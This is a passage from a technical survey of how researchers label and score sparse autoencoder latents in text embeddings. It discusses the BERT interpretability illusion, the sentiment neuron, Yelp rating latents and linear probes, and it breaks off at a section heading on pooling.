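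O'Neill and colleagues prompt GPT-4o with the abstracts that activate the latent most strongly, along with their activations, and random abstracts on which the latent is inactive. The model lists what the active abstracts share, removes anything that also occurs in the inactive ones, and picks the simplest remaining explanation in one to eight words. Shin and Kim show GPT-4o-mini only the sentences with the strongest activations, so it has no inactive examples to help it rule out candidate explanations.

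A latent's label can depend on which examples the labeller sees. One of Shin and Kim's latents is labelled "Music Critical Reception". Of the three sentences they print for it, two report favourable reviews of a song and the third reports mixed ones. Someone who saw only the first two might have labelled it "praise for songs".

### Three ways to judge a label

The Notion researcher found that GPT-4 tended towards labels such as "Coherent, factual English sentences", which fit almost any text. The remedy was a score called normalized aggregate scoring:

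$$S=f_{\text{top}}-f_{\text{inactive}}$$

Here $f_{\text{top}}$ is the share of the most active texts that fit the label and $f_{\text{inactive}}$ is the share of inactive texts that fit it. GPT-4 estimates each share by reading a list of texts and giving one percentage. A label that fits everything scores $1-1=0$, and one that fits all the top texts and no inactive ones scores 1. The score is therefore higher for labels specific to the top texts, but it excludes texts where the latent is active but less so than in the top texts.

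O'Neill and colleagues test whether a label predicts activity on other abstracts. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the label and one abstract at a time, and gives its confidence that the latent is active, from −1 to +1. It does this for three randomly chosen active abstracts and three inactive ones. The score is the Pearson correlation between these confidences and the truth, coded as +1 for active and −1 for inactive. With equal numbers of each, the correlation simplifies to

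$$r=\frac{\bar c_{\text{active}}-\bar c_{\text{inactive}}}{2\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average confidence in each group and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of all six confidences. Because the active abstracts are a random draw, this test reaches the weak and middle activations that the Notion score leaves out. The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics dictionaries and between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science.

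The correlation treats a barely active abstract and the strongest one alike, so a label can score 1 without predicting how strongly the latent activates. It also depends only on the gap between the model's predictions for active and inactive abstracts, relative to the spread of those predictions. If the model gave −0.6 to every active abstract and −0.8 to every inactive one, $r$ would be 1 even though the model predicted that none of them were active. O'Neill and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall and would be zero in this case.

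The score also depends on the model that makes the predictions. In a trial on 50 latents, GPT-3.5's predictions scored about as low with labels written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, as with its own labels. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor predictor rather than a poor label.

Shin and Kim's coherence check removes latents whose top sentences have no common thread. They prompt a model to answer "Unlabelable" in that case and otherwise to name the thread. Because the model gets only the top sentences, the check can't detect a label that is so broad it also fits sentences where the latent is inactive, or one that doesn't fit sentences where the latent is more weakly active.

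### A label that fits only the top

Suppose a latent is active on 400 of 10,000 hotel reviews. The 20 reviews that activate it most strongly all complain about dirty rooms, so a language model proposes the label "complaints about dirty rooms". When the 400 reviews are ranked by activation, the label fits 90 of the 100 reviews in the strongest quarter, 50 in the second, 20 in the third and 10 in the weakest. The latent is inactive on another 330 reviews that contain such complaints, so 500 reviews in the collection complain about dirty rooms.

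Precision is the share of reviews activating the latent that fit the label, and recall is the share of reviews fitting the label that activate the latent. Both depend on the minimum activation that counts as active.

| Reviews counted as active | Number that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 20 | 100% | 4% |
| Strongest 100 | 90 | 90% | 18% |
| Strongest 200 | 140 | 70% | 28% |
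| Strongest 300 | 160 | 53% | 32% |
| All 400 | 170 | 43% | 34% |

The label passes the coherence check. Its normalized aggregate score is $1.00-0.03=0.97$, since 330 of the 9,600 inactive reviews (3%) fit it. Those 330 reviews are two thirds of all the complaints about dirty rooms, but they lower the score by only 0.03 because there are so many inactive reviews. A score of this form is therefore a poor measure of recall when the concept is rare.

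The correlation does better. If the predicting model answered +1 for every review that fits the label and −1 for every other review, the correlation would be about 0.46 in a large balanced sample. But with only three active and three inactive reviews, the label would get a perfect correlation of 1 in about 7% of draws. Across thousands of latents, some bad labels would therefore be among the best-scoring ones.

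Now suppose that most of the remaining active reviews praise spotless rooms, and that the label "comments on how clean the room was" fits 380 of the 400 active reviews and 6% of the inactive ones. This label describes the latent better, with a correlation of about 0.89, but its normalized aggregate score of 0.94 is slightly lower than the wrong label's. The latent activates on both praise and complaints about cleanliness, but a researcher who read only the top 20 reviews would have reported a latent for negative sentiment.

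### The BERT interpretability illusion

Top texts can also mislead when the collection changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT. BERT places a marker at the start of each sentence, and they used the marker's 768-number vector as the sentence's embedding. They embedded 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They then listed the ten sentences in each collection with the highest values for a given coordinate.

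Coordinate 221 seemed to have a different clear meaning in each dataset. Its top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten top-ranked sentences for 25 randomly chosen coordinates and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. They did not know whether the sentences in a set were top-ranked or randomly drawn. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Each coordinate had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

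The most important result for labelling is that random directions, which nobody trained to mean anything, had top sentences as coherent as those of BERT's own coordinates. Coherent top texts are therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. The 14% for random sentences also suggests that a coherence check like Shin and Kim's should include a baseline for how often the model finds a label for sentences drawn at random.

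Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the furthest points in a given direction differ from one collection to the next. A simple classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy. Second, sentences that are close together in the space resemble each other, so any small group at the edge tends to share a subject. Top sentences with a recognisable pattern were spaced more like near neighbours than those without one, but the overlap was slight in both cases (0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1), so this evidence is weaker than that for the first cause. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators differed widely in how many they found.

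Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by a coordinate's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from band to band. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of the combinations of word and coordinate showed such a trend. Only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

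Unlike a BERT coordinate, a sparse latent is inactive on most texts and has a direction selected by training, so it may well be less prone to the illusion. But the labelling procedure is the same, and the Notion researcher named the illusion as a risk of labelling from top texts alone.

### What recent studies find about reliability

The main studies of label reliability from 2025 and 2026 concern dictionaries for language models' internal activations. Their exact figures may not carry over to text embeddings, but the labelling and scoring methods are closely related.

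In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts review a dictionary of 16,384 latents from Google's Gemma 2. Each latent came with 20 example texts, five from each quarter of its activation range, plus labels from three language models and three scores per label. Across the experts' sessions, 45 to 51% of latents were categorized as "well explained" and 43 to 46% as "noisy", meaning that the examples had no coherent pattern. These totals are rough because each expert gave final categories to only about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. On a reference set that one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model, the classifier's judgements were much less accurate than the manual ones, although that set contained many hard cases.

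On the same reference set, Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, which classed 58% of the noisy latents as well explained. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that people would see the pattern the label describes.

Some scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a label and a short text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers on active texts and the share on inactive ones:

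$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\big(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{active})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\big)$$

If "yes" means that a text fits the label, this equals $(1+S)/2$, where the shares in $S$ are calculated over the same texts. It is the Notion score on a different scale.

Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, stores the results of many such tests. In the tests for 500 latents from the language model GPT-2, inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and active texts had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number that inactive texts carry, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

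The labels can still be informative. Chen found no sign that the language models were using the count. In a different test without such cues, a scoring model predicted each token's activation. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The study does, however, give reason not to treat 0.84 as a measure of label quality in itself. A test on whole texts, like that of O'Neill and colleagues, has no marked tokens, but texts that activate the latent could differ in length or format from texts that don't. Scoring shuffled labels on the same texts would show how much such differences contribute to the score.

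A latent with a high label score can also have low recall, meaning that it is inactive on many texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones, without showing it any label. They then checked how often the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by the language model doesn't explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that didn't activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did.

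A failure rate of 6% is fairly low, but the test was lenient in two ways. First, Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often became inactive when the text was shortened, leaving 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Second, the new texts imitated known examples. For the latent in the hotel example, the language model would mostly have written more complaints about dirty rooms in the same style, so the test could have missed many of the differently worded complaints on which the latent is inactive.

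*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested latents on sentences with the same meaning but different wording. The study used 300 sentences and selected latents whose labels described content and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. On an English paraphrase of the same sentence, these latents were inactive in 7 to 15% of cases, depending on the model layer. On Serbian versions, they were inactive in 21 to 30%. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a sentence about a Polish skier only when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne points out that a label doesn't show where it will fail.

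### How far better examples and tests help

One reply is that these findings mostly count against careless labelling. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a label as a hypothesis. The test is whether the label can separate the intended property from alternatives, using texts that weren't used to write it and texts that don't activate the latent but closely resemble those that do. Researchers can also draw examples from the whole activation range, and each of these measures helps with a different problem.

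Contrasting texts rule out labels that fit every text. Random ones do little more, because they usually differ from the active texts in subject. In the hotel example, few random inactive reviews mention cleanliness, so they can't separate "complaints about dirty rooms" from "comments on how clean the room was". A review that praises a spotless room can, because it fits only the second label. For a claim about polarity, the useful contrasts are texts on the same subject with the opposite opinion.

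Sampling the middle and lower range exposes labels that fit only the top. In the example, when the score covers all 400 active reviews, the wrong label falls from 0.97 to 0.39, while the better one scores 0.89. Kim and colleagues sampled all four quarters of the range and still found that about half of the latents lacked a good explanation, but they didn't compare this with labels from top texts alone, so it's unclear how much the wider sampling helped. Most of the failures were noisy latents, for which no short label would be accurate whichever examples a researcher chose.

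Scoring on new texts guards against labels that fit a few examples by accident. Six texts per latent give little protection, and using more would fix that but cost more. The larger limitation is that the new texts normally come from the same collection as the texts used to write the label. Coordinate 221 would probably have passed such a test on Quora questions, because other questions about songs would also have had high values. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. Similarly, a label written from Wikipedia sentences and confirmed on other Wikipedia sentences has not been tested on hotel reviews.

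## Does a single latent track sentiment in reviews?

The strongest evidence that a single number can track a review's sentiment dates from 2017 and comes from a model without a sparse dictionary. Researchers have since trained a sparse dictionary on embeddings of restaurant reviews and found latents that predict star ratings well. Most of these latents appear to track specific complaints, such as rude staff, rather than overall sentiment.

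### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time, here one byte, and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, after each step. This network's state had 4,096 numbers, or units. The network received no information about which reviews were favourable.

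Radford and colleagues represented each review by the model's state after the last byte. They trained an L1-penalized logistic regression classifier on these states, and one unit stood out. On film reviews from IMDB, its values formed two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

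Three conditions favoured such a unit. The network was trained only on reviews, and knowing whether the writer is pleased helps predict much of the text that follows. A recurrent network of this type also updates each unit separately, so its coordinates can't be rotated freely, as those of a text embedding can. The unit could also take values from −1 to 1, so its sign could distinguish positive from negative sentiment.

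The representation did less well on Yelp's business reviews. Using all units and the whole training set, the classifier reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that a network trained on product reviews learns little about hospitality, location or atmosphere.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest later tested whether sentiment classification depends on the unit. They trained classifiers on all units, on all units except that one, and on that one alone.

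| Units used | Film sentences (SST) | Film sentences (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy on SST even rises slightly. So although the unit tracks polarity well, the other units contain most of the same information. Adding them to the sentiment unit helps little because they largely repeat it, which Radford and colleagues' comparison of one unit with all units couldn't show. In 1,000 random draws of 100 units, classifiers trained on the drawn units usually beat the sentiment unit on SST. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which use 100 numbers instead of one, but it shows that the information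 is widespread.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final state depends heavily on how a text ends. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, accuracy with all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews held up with one added word but not with ten.

### How HypotheSAEs finds latents that predict ratings

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome. In one test, the texts are Yelp restaurant reviews and the outcome is the reviewer's rating from one to five stars.

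To build the dictionary, they first embedded 200,000 reviews with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, then trained a TopK autoencoder on the embeddings, with 1,024 latents and $k=32$. The dictionary is narrower than the embedding, which has 1,536 coordinates. They chose the dictionary size at which 20 latents best predicted the ratings of separate validation reviews. Training on reviews gives the autoencoder a good chance of learning latents for praise and complaint.

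The second step selects latents with a regression that predicts the ratings $y$ from the matrix of activations $Z$, which has one row per review and one column per latent:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\|y-Z\beta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ sets more of the weights $\beta$ to zero, and the researchers search for the value that leaves 20 latents.

Next, GPT-4o labels each selected latent. It reads ten reviews from the top tenth of the latent's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth, and names a concept that the first group shares and the second lacks. It does this three times, and the method keeps the label that best separates 100 strongly active reviews from 100 weakly active ones.

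The last step tests the labels without using the latents. GPT-4o-mini marks whether each label applies to each of 10,000 held-out reviews. A second regression then predicts the ratings from these yes-or-no marks. A label counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the 20 labels tested.

The procedure assumes that a good label for a predictive latent will itself be predictive. Movva and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $Z$ now stand for whether a single latent is active and $\hat Z$ for whether its label applies. The separation $S$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. For an outcome scaled to run from 0 to 1,

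$$\big|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)\big|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Suppose the latent and the label each cover 10% of reviews, with precision and recall of 0.8. The bound is $0.2/0.9=0.22$, or about 0.9 stars, since the scale spans four stars. If they each cover 60% of reviews at the same precision and recall, the bound is $0.2/0.4=0.5$, or two stars. The guarantee is therefore weak for properties that most reviews share, probably including a favourable tone.

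### What the Yelp latents follow

Fifteen of the 20 labels were significant, and all 20 together explained 75.5% of the variance in ratings ($R^2=0.755$). The table lists ten of the significant labels, with their wording slightly shortened.

| Label | Difference in stars | $R^2$ of the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme enthusiasm or excitement | +1.45 | 0.23 |
| Exclamation marks that convey praise | +1.41 | 0.23 |
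| Plans to return or order again | +1.20 | 0.17 |
| A dish or restaurant is "the best" | +1.10 | 0.07 |
| Mediocre or average food or experience | −1.84 | 0.31 |
| Dissatisfaction with service, staff or management | −2.25 | 0.61 |
| Food poisoning or its symptoms | −2.32 | 0.02 |
| Dissatisfaction with policies, rules or restrictions | −2.37 | 0.53 |
| Dishonest or unethical business practices | −2.48 | 0.17 |
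| A specific instance of poor customer service | −2.50 | 0.50 |

These figures are based on GPT-4o-mini's marks, not the latents' activations. The value of 0.61 means that GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether a review criticises the service explains 61% of the variance in ratings. The activations of the latent behind that label could explain more or less of it.

A large difference in stars doesn't guarantee a high $R^2$, because a rare property can explain little of the total variance. For a yes-or-no mark that applies to a share $p$ of reviews,

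$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,S^2}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

If the ratings $Y$ have a variance of about 2 (a standard deviation of 1.4 stars), the food poisoning label applies to just under 1% of reviews, dissatisfaction with service to about 40%, and dissatisfaction with policies, rules or restrictions to about 25%. The last figure seems high for such a narrow complaint, so GPT-4o-mini may have applied that label to many reviews that were just generally unhappy. Part of the label's $R^2$ would then come from general negativity rather than complaints about policies.

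Eleven of the 15 significant labels are associated with low ratings. Six of these concern staff or service, and the others concern policies, food safety, food poisoning, dishonesty and mediocrity. The four labels associated with high ratings are closer to general praise, but they explain less of the variance, and at least three of them apply only to strongly enthusiastic reviews. None of the 15 is simply "negative review" or "positive review".

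A rival method, HypoGeniC, uses a language model to propose properties directly from example reviews, and it produced general labels. One, disappointment with the overall dining experience, had an $R^2$ of 0.67 by itself. HypoGeniC's 20 labels together reached 0.775, slightly more than those from the dictionary. Movva and colleagues object that such labels mostly restate the task of predicting the rating, which is a fair objection if the aim is to learn why diners are unhappy. The labels are still relevant to a search for a polarity latent, because one of them predicted ratings better than any single label from the dictionary.

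The labelling method may make the latents look more specific than they are. GPT-4o labels each latent by comparing reviews that activate it strongly with reviews that activate it weakly. If a latent were active on all negative reviews, but most strongly on complaints about staff, both groups would be negative, so GPT-4o would tend to mention the staff and leave out the negativity. The researchers also tried comparing the reviews that activate a latent most strongly with random ones. Those labels tended to be even more specific, which they attribute to the top reviews usually sharing some narrower property. Neither comparison would reliably identify a latent that tracks broad polarity.

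### Reviewing as a topic, polarity, intensity and aspect

Shin and Kim's Wikipedia dictionary has a latent labeled "Critical Reception of Media". One of its top sentences reports overwhelmingly negative reviews of a film, with some positive feedback, and another reports that an album was received positively. Like the "Music Critical Reception" latent, this latent appears to track reviewing as a topic rather than sentiment.

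At least four kinds of latent could be mistaken for a sentiment latent. The table shows how an ideal version of each would respond to invented hotel reviews.

| Review | Reviewing as a topic | Negative polarity | Intensity | Complaint about staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stay was fine. | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| The best hotel I have ever stayed in! | active | inactive | active | inactive |
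| The worst hotel I have ever stayed in! | active | active | active | inactive |
| The bed was rather hard and breakfast a little dull. | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| The receptionist was curt, but we had a pleasant stay. | active | inactive | inactive | active |

The topic latent is active on every review, so it can't separate them. The intensity latent is equally active for the best and the worst hotel, but in a collection where most strong opinions are favourable, it would be active mainly on praise and would correlate with high ratings. The staff latent would correlate with low ratings because rude staff and bad stays often go together, but it would be inactive for the hard bed and active for the pleasant stay.

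The Yelp labels often combine these properties. "Extreme enthusiasm" is positive polarity with high intensity, and "mediocre" is mildly negative polarity with low intensity. The label about exclamation marks could describe a latent that mainly follows punctuation. Other labels combine polarity with an aspect, the particular thing the opinion is about. Movva and colleagues found similar latents in US congressional speeches. Earlier research had found that the phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether the speakers approved of these companies. The dictionary's label, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", includes the stance.

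The size of the dictionary can determine whether an aspect latent includes polarity. Movva and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a dictionary of 16 latents has one for any mention of price, while a dictionary of 32 has separate latents for high and low prices. Only the larger dictionary would distinguish a complaint about high prices from praise for low ones.

### Why polarity suits a sparse code badly

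The sentiment neuron could separate praise from complaint by its sign, but a sparse latent can't, so a dictionary needs either two latents or a single latent that is active only on praise or only on complaints. Suppose, as a simplification, that praise moves an embedding by $a$ in some direction and complaint moves it by $a$ in the opposite direction. If the dictionary's offset is midway between the two, the dictionary can use two latents with opposite directions, and each review activates exactly one of them, with an activation of $a$. If the offset is at the praise end, the dictionary can use one latent, with an activation of $2a$ on complaints and zero on praise.

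If 80% of the reviews are favourable, the single complaint latent is active on only 20% of them, which makes it the sparser solution. A collection with mostly good ratings might therefore produce a latent for negative sentiment with no positive counterpart. But real opinions vary in strength, and if the offset is at the average favourable review, an ecstatic review is more positive than the offset. Encoding that difference requires another latent that points in the opposite direction.

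Another difficulty is that nearly every review has a polarity, so with $k=32$, a pair of polarity latents would take up one of the 32 active latents on almost every review. The dictionary can avoid this by including some negativity in the direction of each specific complaint. A latent for rude staff would then add both the subject and the negative tone to the reconstruction, leaving little for a separate polarity latent to explain. This is related to absorption, in which a specific latent represents part of what a general latent would otherwise represent. The list of specific complaints from Yelp is what one would expect if this happens, but Movva and colleagues did not test for it.

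Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied how dictionaries handle properties that are nearly always present. They examined autoencoders trained on the token vectors of language models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, and called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. To find latents that point in opposite directions, they gave each latent $i$ the score

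$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big(\cos\big(e_i,e_j\big)\cdot\cos\big(d_i,d_j\big)\Big)$$

where $e$ is a latent's encoder row and $d$ its decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Two near-duplicates would also score high, but the researchers found no such pairs. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Such a latent usually has an opposite, and the two together represent one line with two ends. Sun and colleagues saw the same trend in the language model GPT-2 and in TopK autoencoders.

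These pairs don't seem to be an accident of training. When the researchers removed the space spanned by the dense latents from the vectors and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the space spanned by the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect.

If review embeddings behave similarly, polarity would probably appear as a pair of opposed latents, each covering only half of the scale. An analyst could compute the score for a candidate latent and, if it has an opposite, use the difference between their activations, $z_+-z_-$, as a signed measure. However, nobody has shown that dictionaries for text embeddings contain such pairs for sentiment. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe have other roles, such as tracking a token's position or part of speech.

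Dense latents also needn't have a fixed meaning. In one text, one of a pair of latents was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. A dense latent that separates praise from complaint in one set of reviews might therefore separate something else in another.

### One latent, several latents or a linear probe

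Instead of looking for a latent, one can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the embeddings of reviews with known sentiment. A probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, as does a latent before TopK or ReLU sets any values to zero. The probe's weights are trained to separate positive from negative reviews as well as possible, while the latent's are trained to help reconstruct embeddings. With enough representative labelled reviews, a probe should therefore predict sentiment at least about as well as the latent's value before zeroing.

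Setting small values to zero reduces accuracy further. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier for negative reviews scores a random negative review higher than a random positive one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a complaint latent is active on 60% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. It ranks a pair correctly when only the negative review activates it, which happens in $0.60\times0.95=57\%$ of pairs. In another 38%, neither review activates it and they tie. If the latent's strength is uninformative when both reviews activate it, the AUC is about 0.78, despite the low rate of false alarms. Suppose there is also a praise latent, active on 60% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and that the two latents are never active on the same review. Subtracting the praise latent from the complaint latent gives an AUC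 of about 0.87, because the praise latent breaks many of the ties.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and whether an Amazon review gave five stars. They used the last token's vector from a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For the dictionary, they trained a logistic regression on the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Here $k$ is the number of latents the classifier uses, not the number active on a text. On almost all tasks, the AUC rose steadily as $k$ increased from 1 to 512, so a single latent rarely captured all the useful information in the dictionary.

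To compare latents with ordinary probes, the researchers imitated how someone would choose a method in practice. For each of 113 tasks, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They did this first with five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the full vector, and then with latent-based classifiers added. They picked a latent-based classifier on 14 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. Adding these classifiers also didn't help when the training set was small or one class was rare, and when some training labels were wrong, the latent-based classifier did worse than logistic regression. The researchers had expected latents to do better in these conditions, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful properties should be less likely to learn the wrong thing from poor data.

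A smaller experiment on IMDB reviews gave a similar result. The blog post *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)* compared classifiers trained on the internal vectors of two small language models with classifiers trained on their sparse codes, and those trained on the codes did consistently worse. A commenter found one reason, which was that in an early layer only two latents were active, the same two on every review, so the classifier had only two numbers to work with. The author concluded that the dictionary would need to be trained on a lot of sentiment data to find useful sentiment latents.

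Movva and colleagues did roughly that with their Yelp dictionary, and the loss was much smaller. They measured how well ratings could be predicted from the embeddings, all 1,024 latents, the 20 selected latents, and finally the 20 labels. Most of the predictive power remained until the step from selected latents to labels, where $R^2$ fell by 0.06. The activations of the 20 latents must therefore have explained a little over 80% of the variance, and the full embedding not much more. A few latents from a suitable dictionary can thus predict ratings almost as well as a linear probe on text embeddings. Movva and colleagues don't report how well each latent predicts ratings on its own.

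On news headlines, by contrast, much of the loss came at the first stage, when the latents replaced the embeddings. This lowered the AUC by 0.08 on the task of predicting which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. With only about 14,000 headlines, a larger dictionary didn't help. A company with a few thousand customer reviews might face the same problem.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that latents outperformed both a model's internal vectors and simple word counts on safety-related classification tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the latents in that study used all tokens, while the competing probes used only one. In their own tests, latents beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, and on 19.6% when the latents could use every token. The share fell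 to 8.7% once they added a probe with learned weights for how much each token counts, so most of the apparent advantage came from reading the whole text. For detecting happiness in tweets, for example, the best latent-based classifier had an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.851 for the probe with learned weights and 0.787 for a probe on the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent that appears to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and tested it on a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammaticality. To check the labels, they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the votes disagreed with the official labels on 25%. Measured against the votes, the latent and a probe trained on the official labels were about equally accurate overall, but the latent did considerably better on the sentences where the votes and labels disagreed, presumably because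 the probe had learned some of the labelling errors.

This could matter for reviews because stars are an imperfect measure of what a review expresses. Some people give four stars and write only complaints. A probe trained on stars will learn these rating habits, while a latent learned without stars isn't directly trained to reflect them. Choosing the latent by its correlation with stars would bring back part of their influence, though far fewer weights would be fit to the ratings.

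### Measuring a known concept and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong use of autoencoders. In the tasks where autoencoders lose to simpler methods, the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or make a model express it. In their view, autoencoders do better when the researcher has an outcome and wants to know which concepts go with it. The concept can be familiar even if its link to the outcome is not. For example, an analyst may not have known that surprise predicts clicks on a headline.

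By this reasoning, sentiment is a poor target for a latent, because it is a known concept, labelled reviews are plentiful, and a language model can judge polarity directly. The Yelp dictionary is more useful for finding out what dissatisfied diners complain about, and it is cheap to use. Movva and colleagues estimate that running HypoGeniC or another method that relies on language models over all 200,000 reviews would cost more than $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using sparse codes to explore large text collections, for instance to find biases in training data.

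Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the reconstruction containing less information than the original vector. This can't be the full explanation, because a classifier with a limited number of examples could still learn more easily from a code with less information. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this possibility with small and noisy training sets and found no benefit. Their result is stronger evidence against using latents for detection than the loss of information alone.

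They also discuss two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as making a language model less sycophantic, involve known concepts. They answer with a list of open questions from medicine, social science and AI auditing in which the relevant concepts are unknown. The second is that the division is too neat, since autoencoders sometimes do well on known concepts too. They grant this and say they don't mean to rule out such uses.

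Their main argument for using latents for discovery is that mistakes are easy to catch. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can check the texts for that concept directly, without using the activations. A latent that misses half the relevant reviews would make a bad detector, but it can still suggest the right idea. The check catches false leads, but it can't find concepts that no latent tracks well. For example, none of the 15 significant Yelp labels mentions cold or badly cooked food, although HypoGeniC produced such a label with an $R^2$ of 0.29.

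## How do the tokens of a review become one latent value?

In the Yelp dictionary, each latent had one value per review because the autoencoder encoded embeddings of whole reviews. A dictionary for token vectors gives each latent a value on every token, perhaps 200 values for a long review. Researchers have to choose how to combine these values, and their choice affects what the latent appears to track.

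The tokens of a text can become one latent value in three main ways. The dictionary can encode the pooled vector, as in Shin and Kim's work, where the model E5 first averages its token vectors. The dictionary can instead encode each token separately, with pooling afterwards, as in Clavié and colleagues' search system. Or the embedding model's pooling layer can itself contain a learned dictionary, as in NVIDIA's NV-Embed.

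### The pooling rules

Let $a_1,\dots,a_T$ be the values to combine, one for each of $T$ tokens. They can be a latent's activations or whole token vectors. The three common rules are

$$\text{mean}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t,\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_t a_t,\qquad \text{attention}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t a_t,\quad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

For vectors, the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. In attention pooling, a trained part of the model gives each token a score $s_t$. The softmax formula on the right turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the mean if all scores are equal, and close to one token's value if that token's score is far above the rest.

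Mean pooling dilutes a signal found in only a few tokens. Maximum pooling preserves it, but a single outlier can determine the result. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling rules on a language model's own activation vectors, using one task each for environmental, social and governance content. Maximum pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, while the last token's vector did best on the environmental one.

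### Why the order of encoding and pooling matters

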